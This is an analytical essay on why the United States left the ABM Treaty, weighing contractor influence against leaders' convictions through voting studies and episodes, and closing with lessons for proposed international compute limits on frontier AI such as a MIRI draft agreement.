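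Two days before the withdrawal took effect, 31 House members led by Dennis Kucinich of Ohio sued Bush, Powell and Rumsfeld. They argued that a president could end a treaty only with the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or a majority of both chambers. The Constitution sets out how the country joins a treaty but not how it leaves one. Senator Barry Goldwater had brought a similar case in 1979, when President Jimmy Carter ended the American defense treaty with Taiwan. Goldwater won in the trial court and lost on appeal. The Supreme Court then ordered the case dismissed, but no majority agreed on why.

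Judge Bates dismissed the new suit, *Kucinich v. Bush*, on 30 December 2002, when it had 32 plaintiffs. He held that any injury was to Congress as an institution, so individual members could not sue over it. He also held that the question was political, and noted that Congress had not claimed to have lost any right. The Arms Control Association reported that the plaintiffs decided in January not to appeal. No court has settled whether a president needs congressional consent to leave a treaty, but the case showed that a minority of members can't get a ruling while Congress itself is silent.

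### The evidence for contractors' influence

Weapons companies gave more than $14 million in the 2000 election cycle, about $9 million of it to Republicans, according to Hartung and colleagues. They gave Bush nearly five times as much as they gave Al Gore. This is slightly puzzling because Gore was promising the Pentagon an extra $100 billion over ten years and Bush only $45 billion. Missile defense may be the reason, since it was the clearest difference between the two on defense. The companies may also have assumed that Republicans would end up spending more, whatever the candidates promised.

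The World Policy Institute's *Report Documents Domestic “Axis of Influence” Pushing Missile Defense* (2002) found that Bush had appointed 32 former executives, consultants or major shareholders of arms companies to important posts, 17 of them with ties to the largest missile defense contractors. Another count found 22 former associates of the Center for Security Policy, Frank Gaffney's partly contractor-funded group, among his appointees. Rumsfeld joked at the center's dinner in November 2001 that he had thought of calling a staff meeting.

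Hartung concluded in *The Arms Lobby* that the "nuclear weapons industry doesn't need to lobby the Bush Administration" because to a large degree it was the administration. That may be right about purchasing. Peter Teets, who had been Lockheed Martin's chief operating officer, oversaw purchases of military space systems. Edward Aldridge, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, joined Lockheed Martin's board soon after leaving that post. Both could influence which company won a contract, but neither appears in the participants' accounts of the treaty decision.

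The officials who do appear there had looser ties to the companies. Feith's law firm had represented defense companies, including the missile defense contractor Loral. Joseph had helped write a January 2001 report on nuclear forces for the National Institute for Public Policy, a research group whose board included Lockheed Martin's vice president for missile defense programs. His co-authors included Stephen Hadley, who had worked at Lockheed Martin's main law firm and became Rice's deputy. Lockheed Martin owed Vice President Dick Cheney's wife, Lynne, at least $500,000 in deferred fees from her years on its board.

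These ties would justify an ethics inquiry, and they gave contractors easy access to the people who decided. They don't show that any contractor asked for withdrawal, or that such a request changed anyone's mind. Feith's case is the easiest to judge. He had served in the Reagan Pentagon, where Richard Perle and others were already attacking the treaty, and had spent part of the 1990s trying to have a court declare it no longer in force. His clients are therefore an unlikely explanation for his position in 2001.

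After Bush's announcement, Senator Jeff Sessions of Alabama issued a press release calling it "a ringing endorsement of Huntsville and the entire North Alabama defense community". He was openly describing a change in nuclear strategy as good for business at home. But Bush had already decided, so the release is evidence that the local defense industry benefited, not that it influenced the decision. Sessions also sat on the Armed Services Committee, where all twelve Republicans had opposed Levin's restriction. By the World Policy Institute's count, four states (Alabama, California, Virginia and Colorado) received 91% of missile defense prime contracts. They have eight senators, so local work can explain only some of the twelve votes.

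Contractors probably had more effect through the groups they helped fund. The Center for Security Policy had received more than $3 million from corporations by 2002, and groups like it kept opponents of the treaty organized and visible while Democrats held the White House. Those opponents were available when Bush staffed his administration. The effect of the contractors' money is hard to judge, because foundations and wealthy conservatives also supported such groups, and Bush had made his promises before he appointed anyone.

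### Conviction, and a Russia that couldn't retaliate

Joseph and Feith both described the decision as a matter of belief, and the older record supports them. Feith told the Heritage audience that the official argument, based on the end of the Cold War, was incomplete. He said he and his former colleagues had thought the treaty was wrong even during the Cold War, for the moral reasons Reagan gave in 1983. Joseph remembered the permanent government as an obstacle. He said the State Department defended the treaty and the uniformed military had grown used to it, perhaps because missile defense would compete with other weapons for money. The pressure to leave came from a small group in the White House and the Pentagon's civilian leadership.

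Reagan and his advisers had held the same views and had more than seven years to act on them, but they stayed in the treaty, so conviction alone can't account for the timing. Joseph's explanation is that somebody always objected, usually that leaving would wreck arms control or upset the allies. By 2001 the most serious of those arguments, that Moscow would build more missiles, had lost much of its force.

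Russia was short of money. At the December press conference, Cirincione, who thought withdrawal a mistake, projected that Russia would have about 1,000 deployed long-range warheads by 2010, because its Soviet-era weapons were wearing out faster than it could replace them. Without treaty limits, it could put several warheads on each missile and keep about 2,000. He thought 4,000 was possible if relations soured and Russia spent more. Even that worst case was a slower decline from Soviet numbers, whereas in 1985 the Soviet Union could still afford to expand its arsenal.

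Putin did little to carry out his earlier threat to void the two countries' other arms agreements. When the United States gave notice of its withdrawal, he called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. The following May, he and Bush signed the Moscow Treaty, which cut deployed warheads by about two-thirds. The day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia declared itself no longer bound by START II, which had never entered into force. *U.S. Withdraws From ABM Treaty; Global Response Muted* (Boese, 2002) quotes the Russian defense minister calling American missile defenses "virtual" and therefore not in need of an immediate response.

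Russia's weakness made it less risky to leave the treaty, but Russia had also been weak in the 1990s, when Clinton kept it. The United States withdrew only after George W. Bush, who wanted to leave, took office. The defense constituency existed under both presidents, and its size changed much less between 2000 and 2001 than the president's views on the treaty did.

### What the companies gained

Missile defense contracts rose from $2.7 billion in fiscal 2000 to more than $6 billion in fiscal 2004, by Hartung and colleagues' count. Boeing, Lockheed Martin, Raytheon and Northrop Grumman received over 77% of the 2001–2004 total. Boeing's and Lockheed Martin's awards more than doubled, and Raytheon's almost tripled. Northrop Grumman's grew fivefold, though largely because it bought TRW, another big contractor, in 2002.

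Missile defense spending rose from $4.2 billion in fiscal 2000 to $7.7 billion in fiscal 2002, but the increase cannot simply be attributed to the end of the treaty. Congress was already passing the fiscal 2002 budget in September 2001, before Bush gave notice of withdrawal, and the treaty stayed in force for more than eight months of that fiscal year. Much of the growth came from Bush asking for more money and Congress not wanting to refuse him after the September 11 attacks, both of which could have happened with the treaty in place.

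Much of the missile defense that the Bush administration planned to deploy in 2004 and 2005 did not clearly require withdrawal from the treaty. A year after the withdrawal, Boese compared the plan with the treaty's limits in *Missile Defense Post-ABM Treaty*. The improved Patriot and the Navy's ship-based interceptors were theater defenses, which the treaty allowed. The first few interceptors in Alaska might have passed as a test site. Only the second group of ten, due in 2005, plainly required withdrawal. Boese judged the whole plan essentially the same as Clinton's.

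A contractor looking ten years ahead had more reason to want the treaty gone. Once it ended, the Pentagon began studying interceptors that would carry several small kill vehicles, and planned to put three to five armed satellites in orbit for tests as early as 2008. Under the treaty, companies could have done the early research legally but could not have sold the finished weapons. The withdrawal was worth most to them because it allowed those later sales. They may have wanted it for that reason and said so privately, but so far nobody has produced a document in which they did.

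### Building first and testing later

On 17 December 2002 Bush announced that the United States would field ten ground-based interceptors in 2004, six in Alaska and four in California. The system had hit its target in five of eight tests, all under easy conditions. The target carried a transponder that reported its position, and the Pentagon programmed the kill vehicle beforehand with the warhead's expected appearance. The interceptor's real booster was not ready, so every test used a slower substitute. The Pentagon's chief tester, Thomas Christie, wrote in early 2003 that the system "has yet to demonstrate significant operational capability".

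In the last of the eight tests, held in the month of Bush's announcement, the kill vehicle failed to separate from its rocket. In the next two tests, the interceptor never left its silo. By 2005 the Pentagon had nonetheless installed seven interceptors in Alaska and two in California. Officials argued that some defense was better than none and that they could improve it later. These terms were very favorable to contractors, because a failed test no longer delayed an order.

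Members of Congress protected this arrangement, for mixed reasons. Two days after the treaty ended, Ted Stevens of Alaska joined the head of the Missile Defense Agency at Fort Greely for the ceremony to begin work on the silos. The next spring he questioned the agency's plan to put its most powerful new radar on a floating platform instead of on Shemya, Alaska, where Clinton's plan had put it. He may have had technical doubts, but concern for jobs in Alaska would explain his questions just as well.

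John Murtha, a Pennsylvania Democrat, is a better example of how a constituency grows. He had supported Clinton's deferral in 2000 and worried that early deployment would start an arms race. From 2001 to 2006 he received more than $318,000 from missile defense contractors, and he brought work on the program to at least two firms in his district, where Northrop Grumman also opened a facility. Curt Weldon, also of Pennsylvania, had no major missile defense work in his district, yet Huntsville was the third-largest source of contributions to his latest campaign. He was already one of the program's leading advocates, so the Huntsville donors were rewarding an existing ally.

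None of this made individual programs safe. Boeing listed 32 companies in 19 states as working on the Airborne Laser, a 747 that was supposed to shoot down missiles as they rose. The Obama administration ended it. In 2012 Joseph complained that most programs against future long-range missiles had also been ended, and that about four-fifths of the money was going to theater defenses. But the interceptors in Alaska and California survived. Feith noted with satisfaction that former critics had accepted missile defense once in office.

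### Golden Dome and the chances of a new limit

In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a much larger defense, soon called Golden Dome, to protect the whole country against missiles from any rival, including Russia and China. It includes interceptors in orbit, which the treaty had banned. That May he put the cost at $175 billion and said the system would be working within about three years. The same month, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that space-based interceptors alone could cost between $161 billion and $542 billion over twenty years, for a system that could stop only one or two North Korean missiles.

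The program has attracted companies that had no stake in missile defense in 2002. Those seeking work on it in 2025 included SpaceX, which launches rockets and satellites; Palantir, which sells data-analysis and AI software; and Anduril, which builds weapons that rely on AI. In December 2025 the Missile Defense Agency cleared more than a thousand companies to compete for orders under a contract with a ceiling of $151 billion. The ceiling limits the total value of orders but does not guarantee that the agency will spend that much. Many of the companies may never receive an order, but each now has some reason to follow the program.

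A new treaty limit would probably be harder to agree to as a result. In 1972 the ban on space weapons cost American companies almost nothing, because nobody was close to building one. The same ban today would cancel work that companies are competing for. A treaty also needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, so 34 senators can block it. Eight senators from four states could not do that on local interest alone, but a program with suppliers in most states might bring in enough others to do so. Companies would resist a limit on the number of interceptors less than a ban, because they could still sell some.

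Opposition to any new limit on missile defense was well organized long before Golden Dome existed, so contractors would still not be the first obstacle to one. In 2012 Joseph and Rood were already warning against a deal with Russia that would cap interceptor speeds, although the Obama administration had proposed no such treaty. They objected on principle, and a president who shared their view would not have needed contractors to persuade him against negotiating.

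## Contracts or convictions: the voting studies and the episodes compared

No document from the six episodes shows a contractor changing a decision about the treaty, but a senator who switched a vote to protect a factory would have had little reason to record that motive. Political scientists have therefore looked for parochial voting in the roll calls. If legislators support weapons because the contracts benefit their own state or district, those with missile defense work at home should support missile defense more than colleagues who share their party and outlook but have no such work.

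Most of the studies found little sign of this. They are fairly good evidence about what affects floor votes in Congress, but much weaker evidence about contractors' overall influence.

### The ABM votes of 1968–1970

Bernstein and Anthony (1974), in *The ABM Issue in the Senate, 1968–1970*, compared three explanations for senators' positions: ideology, party loyalty and the economic benefits their states might expect. They combined several votes from each year into a scale, on the principle that a senator who supports a drastic cut should also support every milder one. On 12 August 1970, 33 senators voted to delete money for further work on Safeguard's first two sites (Voteview, *91st Congress > Senate > Vote 482*), and 47 voted for Cooper's milder proposal to stop only the additional sites. If both votes measured the same attitude, nearly all of the 33 should have been among the 47. The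 1970 votes fit this pattern perfectly, and the 1969 votes came very close.

The close fit is awkward for the parochial hypothesis. Voteview's *91st Congress > Senate > Vote 56*, which is part of the 1969 scale, was on an amendment that would have let Safeguard go ahead except for buying operational missiles. The companies that made the missiles had much more to lose from it than those that made the radars. If contracts drove the voting, senators should have split according to what their states built, and the votes would have lined up less neatly. (The scale does leave room for about five exceptions among nearly 500 individual votes, so a few such senators could be hiding in it.)

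Bernstein and Anthony concluded that senators' positions reflected ideology rather than party or benefits to their states, and that the link with ideology grew stronger each year. Nearly every senator who changed sides between 1968 and 1970 moved to the side that matched his ideology.

Some of that movement probably came from the change of party in the White House. In June 1968, when a Democratic president wanted the system, a proposal to hold back ABM money for a year got only 34 votes, according to Voteview's *90th Congress > Senate > Vote 469*. Fourteen months later, under Nixon, Cooper-Hart got 49. An election in between had changed some of the membership, but liberal Democrats also no longer had to oppose their own president. Bernstein and Anthony cite another scholar's observation that this freed these Democrats to express dovish views.

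"Ideology" in these studies also means something looser than a theory of nuclear war. Wildavsky (1969), in *The Politics of ABM*, noticed that the two sides had swapped positions on deterrence. ABM supporters had mostly believed in deterrence and were now challenging it, while opponents, mostly on the left, had distrusted it and were now defending it.

James Clotfelter's study of the same period did find a local effect, from military jobs rather than contracts. He compared senators' records on 11 defense votes in 1969 with the military contracts and jobs in their states. *In Defense of Homeland, Pork, or Ideology?* (Byers 2006) reports that the link with contracts was weak enough to be chance, but the link with Defense Department employment was not. These were simple correlations, however, and many large bases were in the conservative South, so the link with jobs may have reflected ideology.

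### Votes from the 1990s and 2004

Bernstein and Anthony expected economic incentives to matter more in the House, where districts are smaller. Jarvis (2001), in *The Phantom Menace*, could test this because he scored both House members and senators of the 1990s on how consistently they voted for missile defense. He counted a member as having a local interest if the state or district received more than $100 million for missile defense research, or was close enough to a contractor's site for the site's workers to live there. He also accounted for party, ideology, donations from defense companies' political action committees, and seats on the Armed Services Committees.

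Party and ideology explained most of the voting in both chambers. With other factors held constant, being a Republican raised a senator's score by about 57 points out of 100. Having a local site raised a member's score by about 6 points in the Senate and 2 in the House, and either difference could easily be due to chance.

Jarvis's result rules out an effect of contracts comparable to that of party, but not a modest one. Only seven states, and so 14 senators on any given bill, counted as having a local interest. With so few, the usual margin of error around the 6-point estimate runs from about −3 to +15. Republican scores also had almost no room to rise, since a conservative Republican with no local site, no donations and no committee seat already scored above 99.

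Byers ran a similar test on three Senate votes from June 2004. In the first, the Senate voted 57 to 42 against an amendment to delay deployment of the ground-based interceptors until realistic tests had confirmed that they worked. She measured local benefit by the state's total defense contracts and, separately, by its missile defense contracts, and controlled for ideology, seats on the Armed Services Committee and the military share of the state's population. Neither kind of contract had a statistically significant effect on any of the votes, while ideology had one on all three. A committee seat was associated with opposition to the testing requirement, but only on the first vote.

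This was an undergraduate thesis, and the votes came within a week of each other in a single dispute, so they are weaker evidence than three separate tests would be. Bill Nelson of Florida and Ben Nelson of Nebraska, both Democrats on the Armed Services Committee, make a useful comparison. Florida had about $21 million in missile defense contracts, while Nebraska was below the median. By Byers's account, both senators broke with their party on the first vote and voted with it on the last.

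Contracts may also matter only at certain times. Pasley (2012), in *Senate Voting On the Strategic Defense Initiative*, used three SDI votes to examine the effect of the 1991 Gulf War. Besides party and ideology, he considered how much a senator's state might gain from SDI and whether the senator faced re-election in 1992. He hypothesized that the Patriot missile's apparent success had won over Democrats, senators whose states would benefit, and senators seeking another term. This is plausible, though it is a hypothesis and not a finding. A senator with a contractor at home may need an outside event to make support easy to defend, and a study that pools a decade of votes could miss this effect.

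### Why these tests are hard

In a hypothetical Senate, 20 members come from states where a company builds missile defenses and 80 from states where none does. A missile defense bill gets 16 votes from the first group, or 80%, and 32 from the second, or 40%. That looks like strong support for the parochial hypothesis.

Now suppose that 15 of the 20 senators from contract states are conservatives, compared with 20 of the 80 from other states. Every conservative votes for the bill, and so does one liberal in five. That accounts for all the votes in favor, which come from 15 conservatives and 1 liberal in the contract states and 20 conservatives and 12 liberals in the rest. Among senators with the same outlook, contracts make no difference. A regression, which makes this kind of comparison for several factors at once, would put their effect at zero.

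Different histories could produce that zero. The companies may have settled in conservative states because land was cheap. The Pentagon may have steered work to senators who already supported it, in which case the votes attracted the contracts. Or the factories may have helped make their senators conservative, because defense workers elected hawks who then spent years looking after the employer. In that last case the contracts did produce votes, but the regression attributes their effect to ideology.

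Some political scientists have proposed a similar theory. *Defense Department Spending and "Hawkish" Voting in the House of Representatives* describes how legislators who begin by serving local employers may end up supporting whatever the Defense Department wants, which Craig Liske and Barry Rundquist called "agency-serving" behavior. The article describes earlier tests of a link between military spending and Senate votes as inconclusive, with some support for a link.

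The ideology scores are also not a fully independent measure of what a senator believes, because scholars often calculate them from members' whole voting records, including the missile defense votes they are trying to explain. A few votes among hundreds won't distort a score much.

The invented Senate also shows how little these tests can reveal about a close vote. It has only five liberals from contract states. If a company persuades one more of them, their support doubles from 20% to 40%, but a difference of one senator isn't statistically significant. In August 1969, one senator could have decided Safeguard's future. The regressions make it unlikely that contracts changed many votes, but they can't show whether a contract changed that senator's vote.

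### What roll calls leave out

A vote that appears to be for or against missile defense can be a choice between kinds of missile defense. In July 1990 Jeff Bingaman of New Mexico and Richard Shelby of Alabama, both Democrats, proposed cutting SDI's space-based interceptors while protecting long-term work such as lasers. The Heritage Foundation's *Why Bush Should Prepare His Veto of the Senate SDI Proposal* attacked the amendment as a threat to the whole program, and a simple count of votes would probably class its sponsors as opponents. But New Mexico had the Los Alamos laboratory, and Alabama had Huntsville, where most of the work was on ground-based systems. Both men may have been protecting local projects from a competitor, or they may simply have thought the interceptors weren't ready.

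Much of the bargaining happens in committee. In April 1992 the Senate Appropriations Committee approved a bill that would have taken $1.3 billion from SDI and $1 billion from the B-2 bomber to keep building the Seawolf submarine, according to Spring (1992), in *Confronting Byrd's Attacks on SDI*. Submarines also have a constituency, so when money is short, parochial pressure may work against missile defense as often as for it. A study of missile defense contracts alone will miss the pressure against it.

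Party leaders also decide what reaches a vote and in what form. House Republicans withdrew the Defend America Act in 1996, so no House roll call shows who would have supported it. In the Senate it got only a procedural vote, which Voteview's *104th Congress > Senate > Vote 770* puts at 53 to 46, short of the 60 needed. Senator Cochran's later bill fell one vote short of 60 in September 1998, when the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Bid to Revive ‘Star Wars’ Falls Short* reported a vote of 59 to 41. Six months later an amended version passed by 97 to 3, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate OKs Plans for Missile Defense*. Contracts can hardly have moved much between states in that time, and the second vote left almost no disagreement for a regression to explain.

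Because floor votes attract publicity, Jarvis also counted which bills members cosponsored, something companies notice but few voters do. In the House, defense donations were the only factor that clearly predicted cosponsorship. The gap between a member who received nothing and the one who received the most was about half the length of his scale, and donations mattered in both parties. This is the strongest statistical sign of contractor influence in any of these studies.

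Jarvis's finding needs some discounting because all the factors together explained only about 4% of the differences between House members, and donations had no detectable effect in the Senate as a whole. Jarvis also left open whether the companies were buying support or rewarding it. Even if they were buying it, they got members' names on bills, many of which never reached the floor.

### Wider local interests

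Local interests may matter more than a list of contracts suggests. *Economic interests and congressional voting on security issues* (2008) uses key Senate votes from 1947 to 2000 to challenge the usual emphasis on ideology. It argues that earlier research looked only at who supplies military goods and ignored constituents' stakes in the broader goals of security policy. For example, a state that exports heavily to an allied country has a reason to want that country defended, even if the state makes no weapons. The article adds that the effect of ideology on these votes changed enormously over time, so a strong result from 1970 or 2004 may not hold for other decades.

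That argument is a good one for foreign aid or troops abroad, but it is harder to apply to national missile defense. People in every state would have wanted protection from nuclear attack, and no region's trade obviously depended on the ABM Treaty.

Public opinion is another local influence. In *Constituency Opinion and Congressional Policy Making*, Bartels compared House votes on defense spending in Reagan's first year with district opinion during the 1980 campaign. He estimated that public demand for more spending added almost $17 billion, or about 10%, to the Pentagon's fiscal 1982 appropriation. Representatives clearly responded to their districts, but a district can want a bigger military without having a weapons plant. District opinion is therefore a third possible explanation for votes, alongside ideology and contracts, and some of what looks like a member's conviction may be the voters'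 opinion.

### Contractors stayed while control of Congress changed

Jarvis also compared the missile defense budgets that Congress authorized with what presidents had requested. Congress authorized less than 90% of the request in every year from fiscal 1990 to 1995, when Democrats controlled it, under both George H. W. Bush and Clinton. Under Republican control, it authorized more than 110% in four of the next five years. The exception was fiscal 1999, when Congress cut about $294 million from THAAD after two more failed tests.

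The timing of this switch from cutting to adding fits party control much better than contractors' donations, which John Pike had blamed. The big contractors were there in both periods, and Congress changed direction in the first budget after the 1994 election. The THAAD cut is also evidence against Pike's explanation, because a program with a powerful lobby shouldn't have lost money for missing its targets.

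Conviction alone doesn't explain the timing either. In *The Strange Rebirth of Missile Defense*, Musgrave notes that few Republicans in Congress objected when the Clinton administration ended SDI in 1993. The Heritage Foundation's articles on North Korea's nuclear program in 1993 and 1994 recommended negotiation and did not mention missile defense. After the 1994 election, conservatives treated missile defense as urgent. Their beliefs had presumably changed little in a year or two, but they now had a Congress that could act on them and a Democratic president to run against. Musgrave attributes the revival to an alliance between committed activists and party strategists, and prefers this explanation to the theory that it was a giveaway to contractors.

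The strategists could not always win enough votes. In February 1995 the House voted 218 to 212 to rank national missile defense below theater defense and the readiness of ordinary forces. About two dozen Republicans voted with the Democrats, though one later said he had been confused.

### The episodes side by side

| Episode | What the program had to lose | Who pressed for it | Who resisted | What decided the outcome |
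|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard vote, 1969 | Deployment, though probably not research | Nixon and his staff | Outside scientists, city residents, half the Senate | Most likely the president's lobbying |
| Treaty and closure, 1972–1983 | Most of its sites, then Grand Forks and a new prototype | Pentagon leaders and the Army's missile defense agency | Arms control officials, then Congress | The treaty's limits and doubts about the site's value |
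| Start of SDI, 1983 | Little, since its budget was already small | Reagan, his staff, Teller and High Frontier | Hardly anyone, because few knew | Reagan's own decision |
| Reinterpretation, 1985–1993 | Full tests of space weapons, but not its research contracts | Perle and Weinberger | Nunn, Levin and several allies | Congress's control of the money |
| National missile defense, 1991–2000 | A commitment to deploy | Republican leaders and activists, some with contractors' money | Clinton, the Joint Chiefs, Republicans worried about the deficit | Cost and a veto at first, then North Korea's launch and election politics |
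| Withdrawal, 2001–2002 | Future sales of mobile and space weapons | White House staff and the Pentagon's civilian leaders | Powell and Senate Democrats | A president who wanted to leave, and a weak Russia |

Two of these episodes went against the program while its contractors were still fully in business. The closing of Grand Forks is the weaker evidence because its builders had finished their work. In 1987, however, SDI had hundreds of contractors, and the Senate still held the program to the narrow interpretation of the ABM Treaty.

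Fourteen years later, Carl Levin tried to pass almost the same restriction and failed. Democrats chaired the Armed Services Committee both times, so his failure was not the result of a Republican takeover of the Senate. The first effort had far broader support. According to American Foreign Relations' *Cold War Termination*, the White House's push to reinterpret the treaty had united Democrats and the Joint Chiefs of Staff behind its established meaning. In 2001 only Democrats backed Levin's restriction in committee, and they dropped it after September 11.

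The treaty had lost its Republican defenders. A Republican president signed it, and in 1969 two of the three senators who offered the main amendments against Safeguard, Cooper and Smith, were Republicans. Jarvis found that only two Republicans cosponsored any of the bills he studied that might have slowed missile defense. Contractors may have contributed to this change by funding conservative research groups, but Reagan's personal attachment to SDI is a simpler explanation. Musgrave describes a party in which supporting missile defense had become a way to show loyalty to Reagan.

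### Which steps needed a constituency

Contractors had the least to do with the decisions that most weakened the treaty: Reagan's launch of SDI, the broad interpretation and Bush's withdrawal. All three came from the convictions of leaders at the top of the government and would probably have happened even with a much smaller defense industry.

The 1999 act is harder to judge, because contractors helped pay for the campaign behind it. They probably made that campaign louder and perhaps faster. But it took North Korea's launch and the Clinton administration's own shift to win over the Democrats, so the act probably did not depend on the companies.

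The constituency mattered most in keeping programs in existence. The 1997 agreements on theater defenses would have had little purpose if the Army had not been developing THAAD. SDI's survival after Reagan left office is also hard to explain without the laboratories, program offices and firms that kept proposing new versions. Neither case required anyone to lobby against the treaty.

Their work also made withdrawal easier to justify. Bush's staff argued that the treaty was about to block particular tests, and without a missile defense program there would have been no tests to block. Bush could still legally have given notice in 2001 without a program, but the White House would have had much more trouble answering if Powell had asked what the United States would gain by leaving.

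## What the record suggests for lasting limits on AI

No binding treaty limits the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, which was to meet by November, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. They also agreed to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. Neither arrangement includes verification or enforcement, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* In November President Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Any lesson from the ABM Treaty for AI is therefore an inference from one case, which concerned a weapon only governments buy.

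Researchers have nevertheless started drafting AI agreements, and the ABM Treaty's weak points are a useful check on their work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a long draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California group that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. It proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs using more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and monitor those above 10^22. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) cites an estimate that by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 operations, ten times the proposed limit. Scher and colleagues concede that governments don't yet have the political will to adopt the agreement.

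### Research left free

If the ABM Treaty had banned research, satellites could not have verified compliance, and the ban probably wouldn't have prevented SDI. Restricting field tests at the permitted ranges would have been more practical. Congress's seven-year ban on prototypes showed that this kind of limit could hold, and restricting tests would have left later presidents with less to expand.

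Unrestricted research would weaken a limit on AI much faster. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for four years under a fixed ban on training runs above 10^24 operations, a legal run could produce a model that would have taken 81 times as much computing when the ban began. Some advances also arrive all at once. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing required by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate.

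The MIRI draft therefore restricts research on better general training methods, more efficient AI chips, and ways to spread training across many small sites. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal. To catch violations, governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers, and allow only approved methods in monitored training runs, so an unfamiliar method would itself be evidence of forbidden research. The draft estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the restricted research. That makes enforcement more manageable, though a small team using a different approach and ordinary computers could still escape notice.

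Missile defense contractors could accept a treaty that let their research continue, but a ban on frontier AI research would give every leading AI company a reason to oppose the agreement from the start.

### Definitions that age

Plainer language than "currently consisting of" would have avoided the dispute over lasers, but the Soviets had resisted it. A definition based only on function would have left other disputes, such as how well a theater defense had to work against long-range missiles before it counted as an ABM system.

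Scher and colleagues would like to limit AI systems by what they can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They limit computing power instead because inspectors can measure it. People still disagree over what to count, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposed treaties. Some would count only the computing used for a model's initial training, while others would include the computing used to improve and run it later. Under the first rule, a company could stay below the limit in initial training and do more of its computing in the later stages.

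The MIRI draft closes part of that gap. It counts later training, with a stricter limit of 10^23 operations for models that existed before the agreement. It also presumes that unauthorized training above the limits is aimed at superintelligence, so a government could not defend a violation by claiming a harmless purpose. But its rules on training methods don't cover techniques that leave the model itself unchanged, such as better prompting. The draft acknowledges that new prompting methods could make an old model perform much better.

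The draft also lets a technical body revise the numbers. Its director could tighten a limit at once if waiting would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council would begin with two members, the United States and China, each with a veto. If they disagreed, the old number would return while training methods kept improving, so the limit would in effect loosen without a vote. If the threshold instead fell every year unless both governments agreed to stop, the side that wanted more freedom would have to persuade the other. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposed an earlier ban, with a meeting in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold, but a meeting would not guarantee a decision.

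### Permitted systems that can become forbidden ones

The test limits in the 1997 agreements on theater defenses would have been easier to settle in 1972, before the Army had the THAAD program to protect. Even then, they would not have capped the number of interceptors.

The comparable problem for AI is the data center, because the same chips can run an existing model or train a new one. The MIRI draft would let companies keep their chips but would require any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full speed, they would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to reach the ban at 10^24, so a small hidden cluster poses little threat while methods stay the same.

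A large legal facility is more worrying. If monitoring failed, one with 100,000 H100s could perform 10^24 operations in under three hours at full speed, or under six at half speed. The construction of a large radar gave the other side years of warning, but a government that already has the chips does not need to build anything.

To reduce this risk, inspectors could slow the connections between chips, since training needs much faster connections than running a model. They could also order a facility to shut down if they couldn't verify its use. Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips, which might force a violator to spend a decade or more rebuilding. They decided against it because people would lose the benefits of existing AI. That choice is understandable, but it leaves chip makers and data center owners in business, with a continuing reason to ask for looser rules.

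The plan also assumes that running existing models is fairly safe. If those models could do much of the work of AI research, inspectors would have to control how people used them as well as how companies trained new ones. In August 2025, the draft described the systems of the time as not obviously capable enough for this to matter, but it predicted that monitoring would become harder the longer governments waited.

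### Who decides what the text means

The Reagan administration adopted the broad interpretation of the ABM Treaty on its own, and Congress had to restrict money for tests to keep the administration from acting on it. A joint commission able to issue binding rulings might have ended the dispute sooner, but neither superpower was likely to accept one.

The MIRI draft has a stronger check on individual training runs than anything in the ABM Treaty, which relied on each country to judge its own tests and on the other to complain afterward. Under the draft, American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve any run above 10^22 operations in writing, at the site, before it began, so an American president who adopted a convenient new interpretation would still need a Chinese inspector's signature.

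The draft is weaker on larger disputes. A government accused of a violation would have five days to explain itself, and the Executive Council could then consider the case. But the council decides by consensus, so the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself. Either could also block a short-notice inspection of a suspected site, which also requires consensus.

If the council deadlocked, a government could still act alone. The draft authorizes sabotage, and military strikes as a last resort, against a country that appears to be developing superintelligence, and the council reviews the action afterward. A self-serving interpretation of this draft could lead to an air strike, whereas under the ABM Treaty the worst result would have been a forbidden test. The stated rationale is that countries would act in self-defense anyway and that written rules would restrain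 them. Even so, the draft needs a quicker and more independent way to settle disputes than giving two rivals vetoes.

The draft also gives legislatures no vote on amendments, which take effect when the council agrees. If asked to approve such a treaty, the Senate could protect itself with a condition like the one it attached to the INF Treaty.

### How a country leaves

Scher and colleagues reuse the ABM Treaty's exit clause almost word for word, which would let a country withdraw if it decided that "extraordinary events" related to the agreement had jeopardized its supreme interests. They double the notice period to twelve months and add a much harsher requirement that the departing country send its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment abroad or make them permanently unusable.

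The other members could probably enforce this against a small country with few chips. It is hard to imagine the United States or China complying, because a government determined to resume AI development would have to give up the equipment it needed. The paper also mentions a more credible version, in which each government could shut down the other's chips remotely. The shutdown mechanism would have to be installed before anyone wanted to leave, and each country would have to trust the other not to use it in an unrelated crisis.

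A longer notice period by itself would probably not have saved the ABM Treaty, since Congress barely used the six months it had. Requiring a vote in Congress would have been a more serious obstacle to withdrawal, at least before September 11.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) compares the exit terms of eight earlier treaties, including the ABM Treaty, and recommends a shorter notice period of four months. Finke's concern is that a country outside the agreement could start building a competitive data center. The fastest such project so far took about four months, and members would need to be free of the agreement by the time it was finished. Without such a rival, he would leave out the withdrawal clause, partly because of how countries used the withdrawal clauses in the ABM Treaty and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

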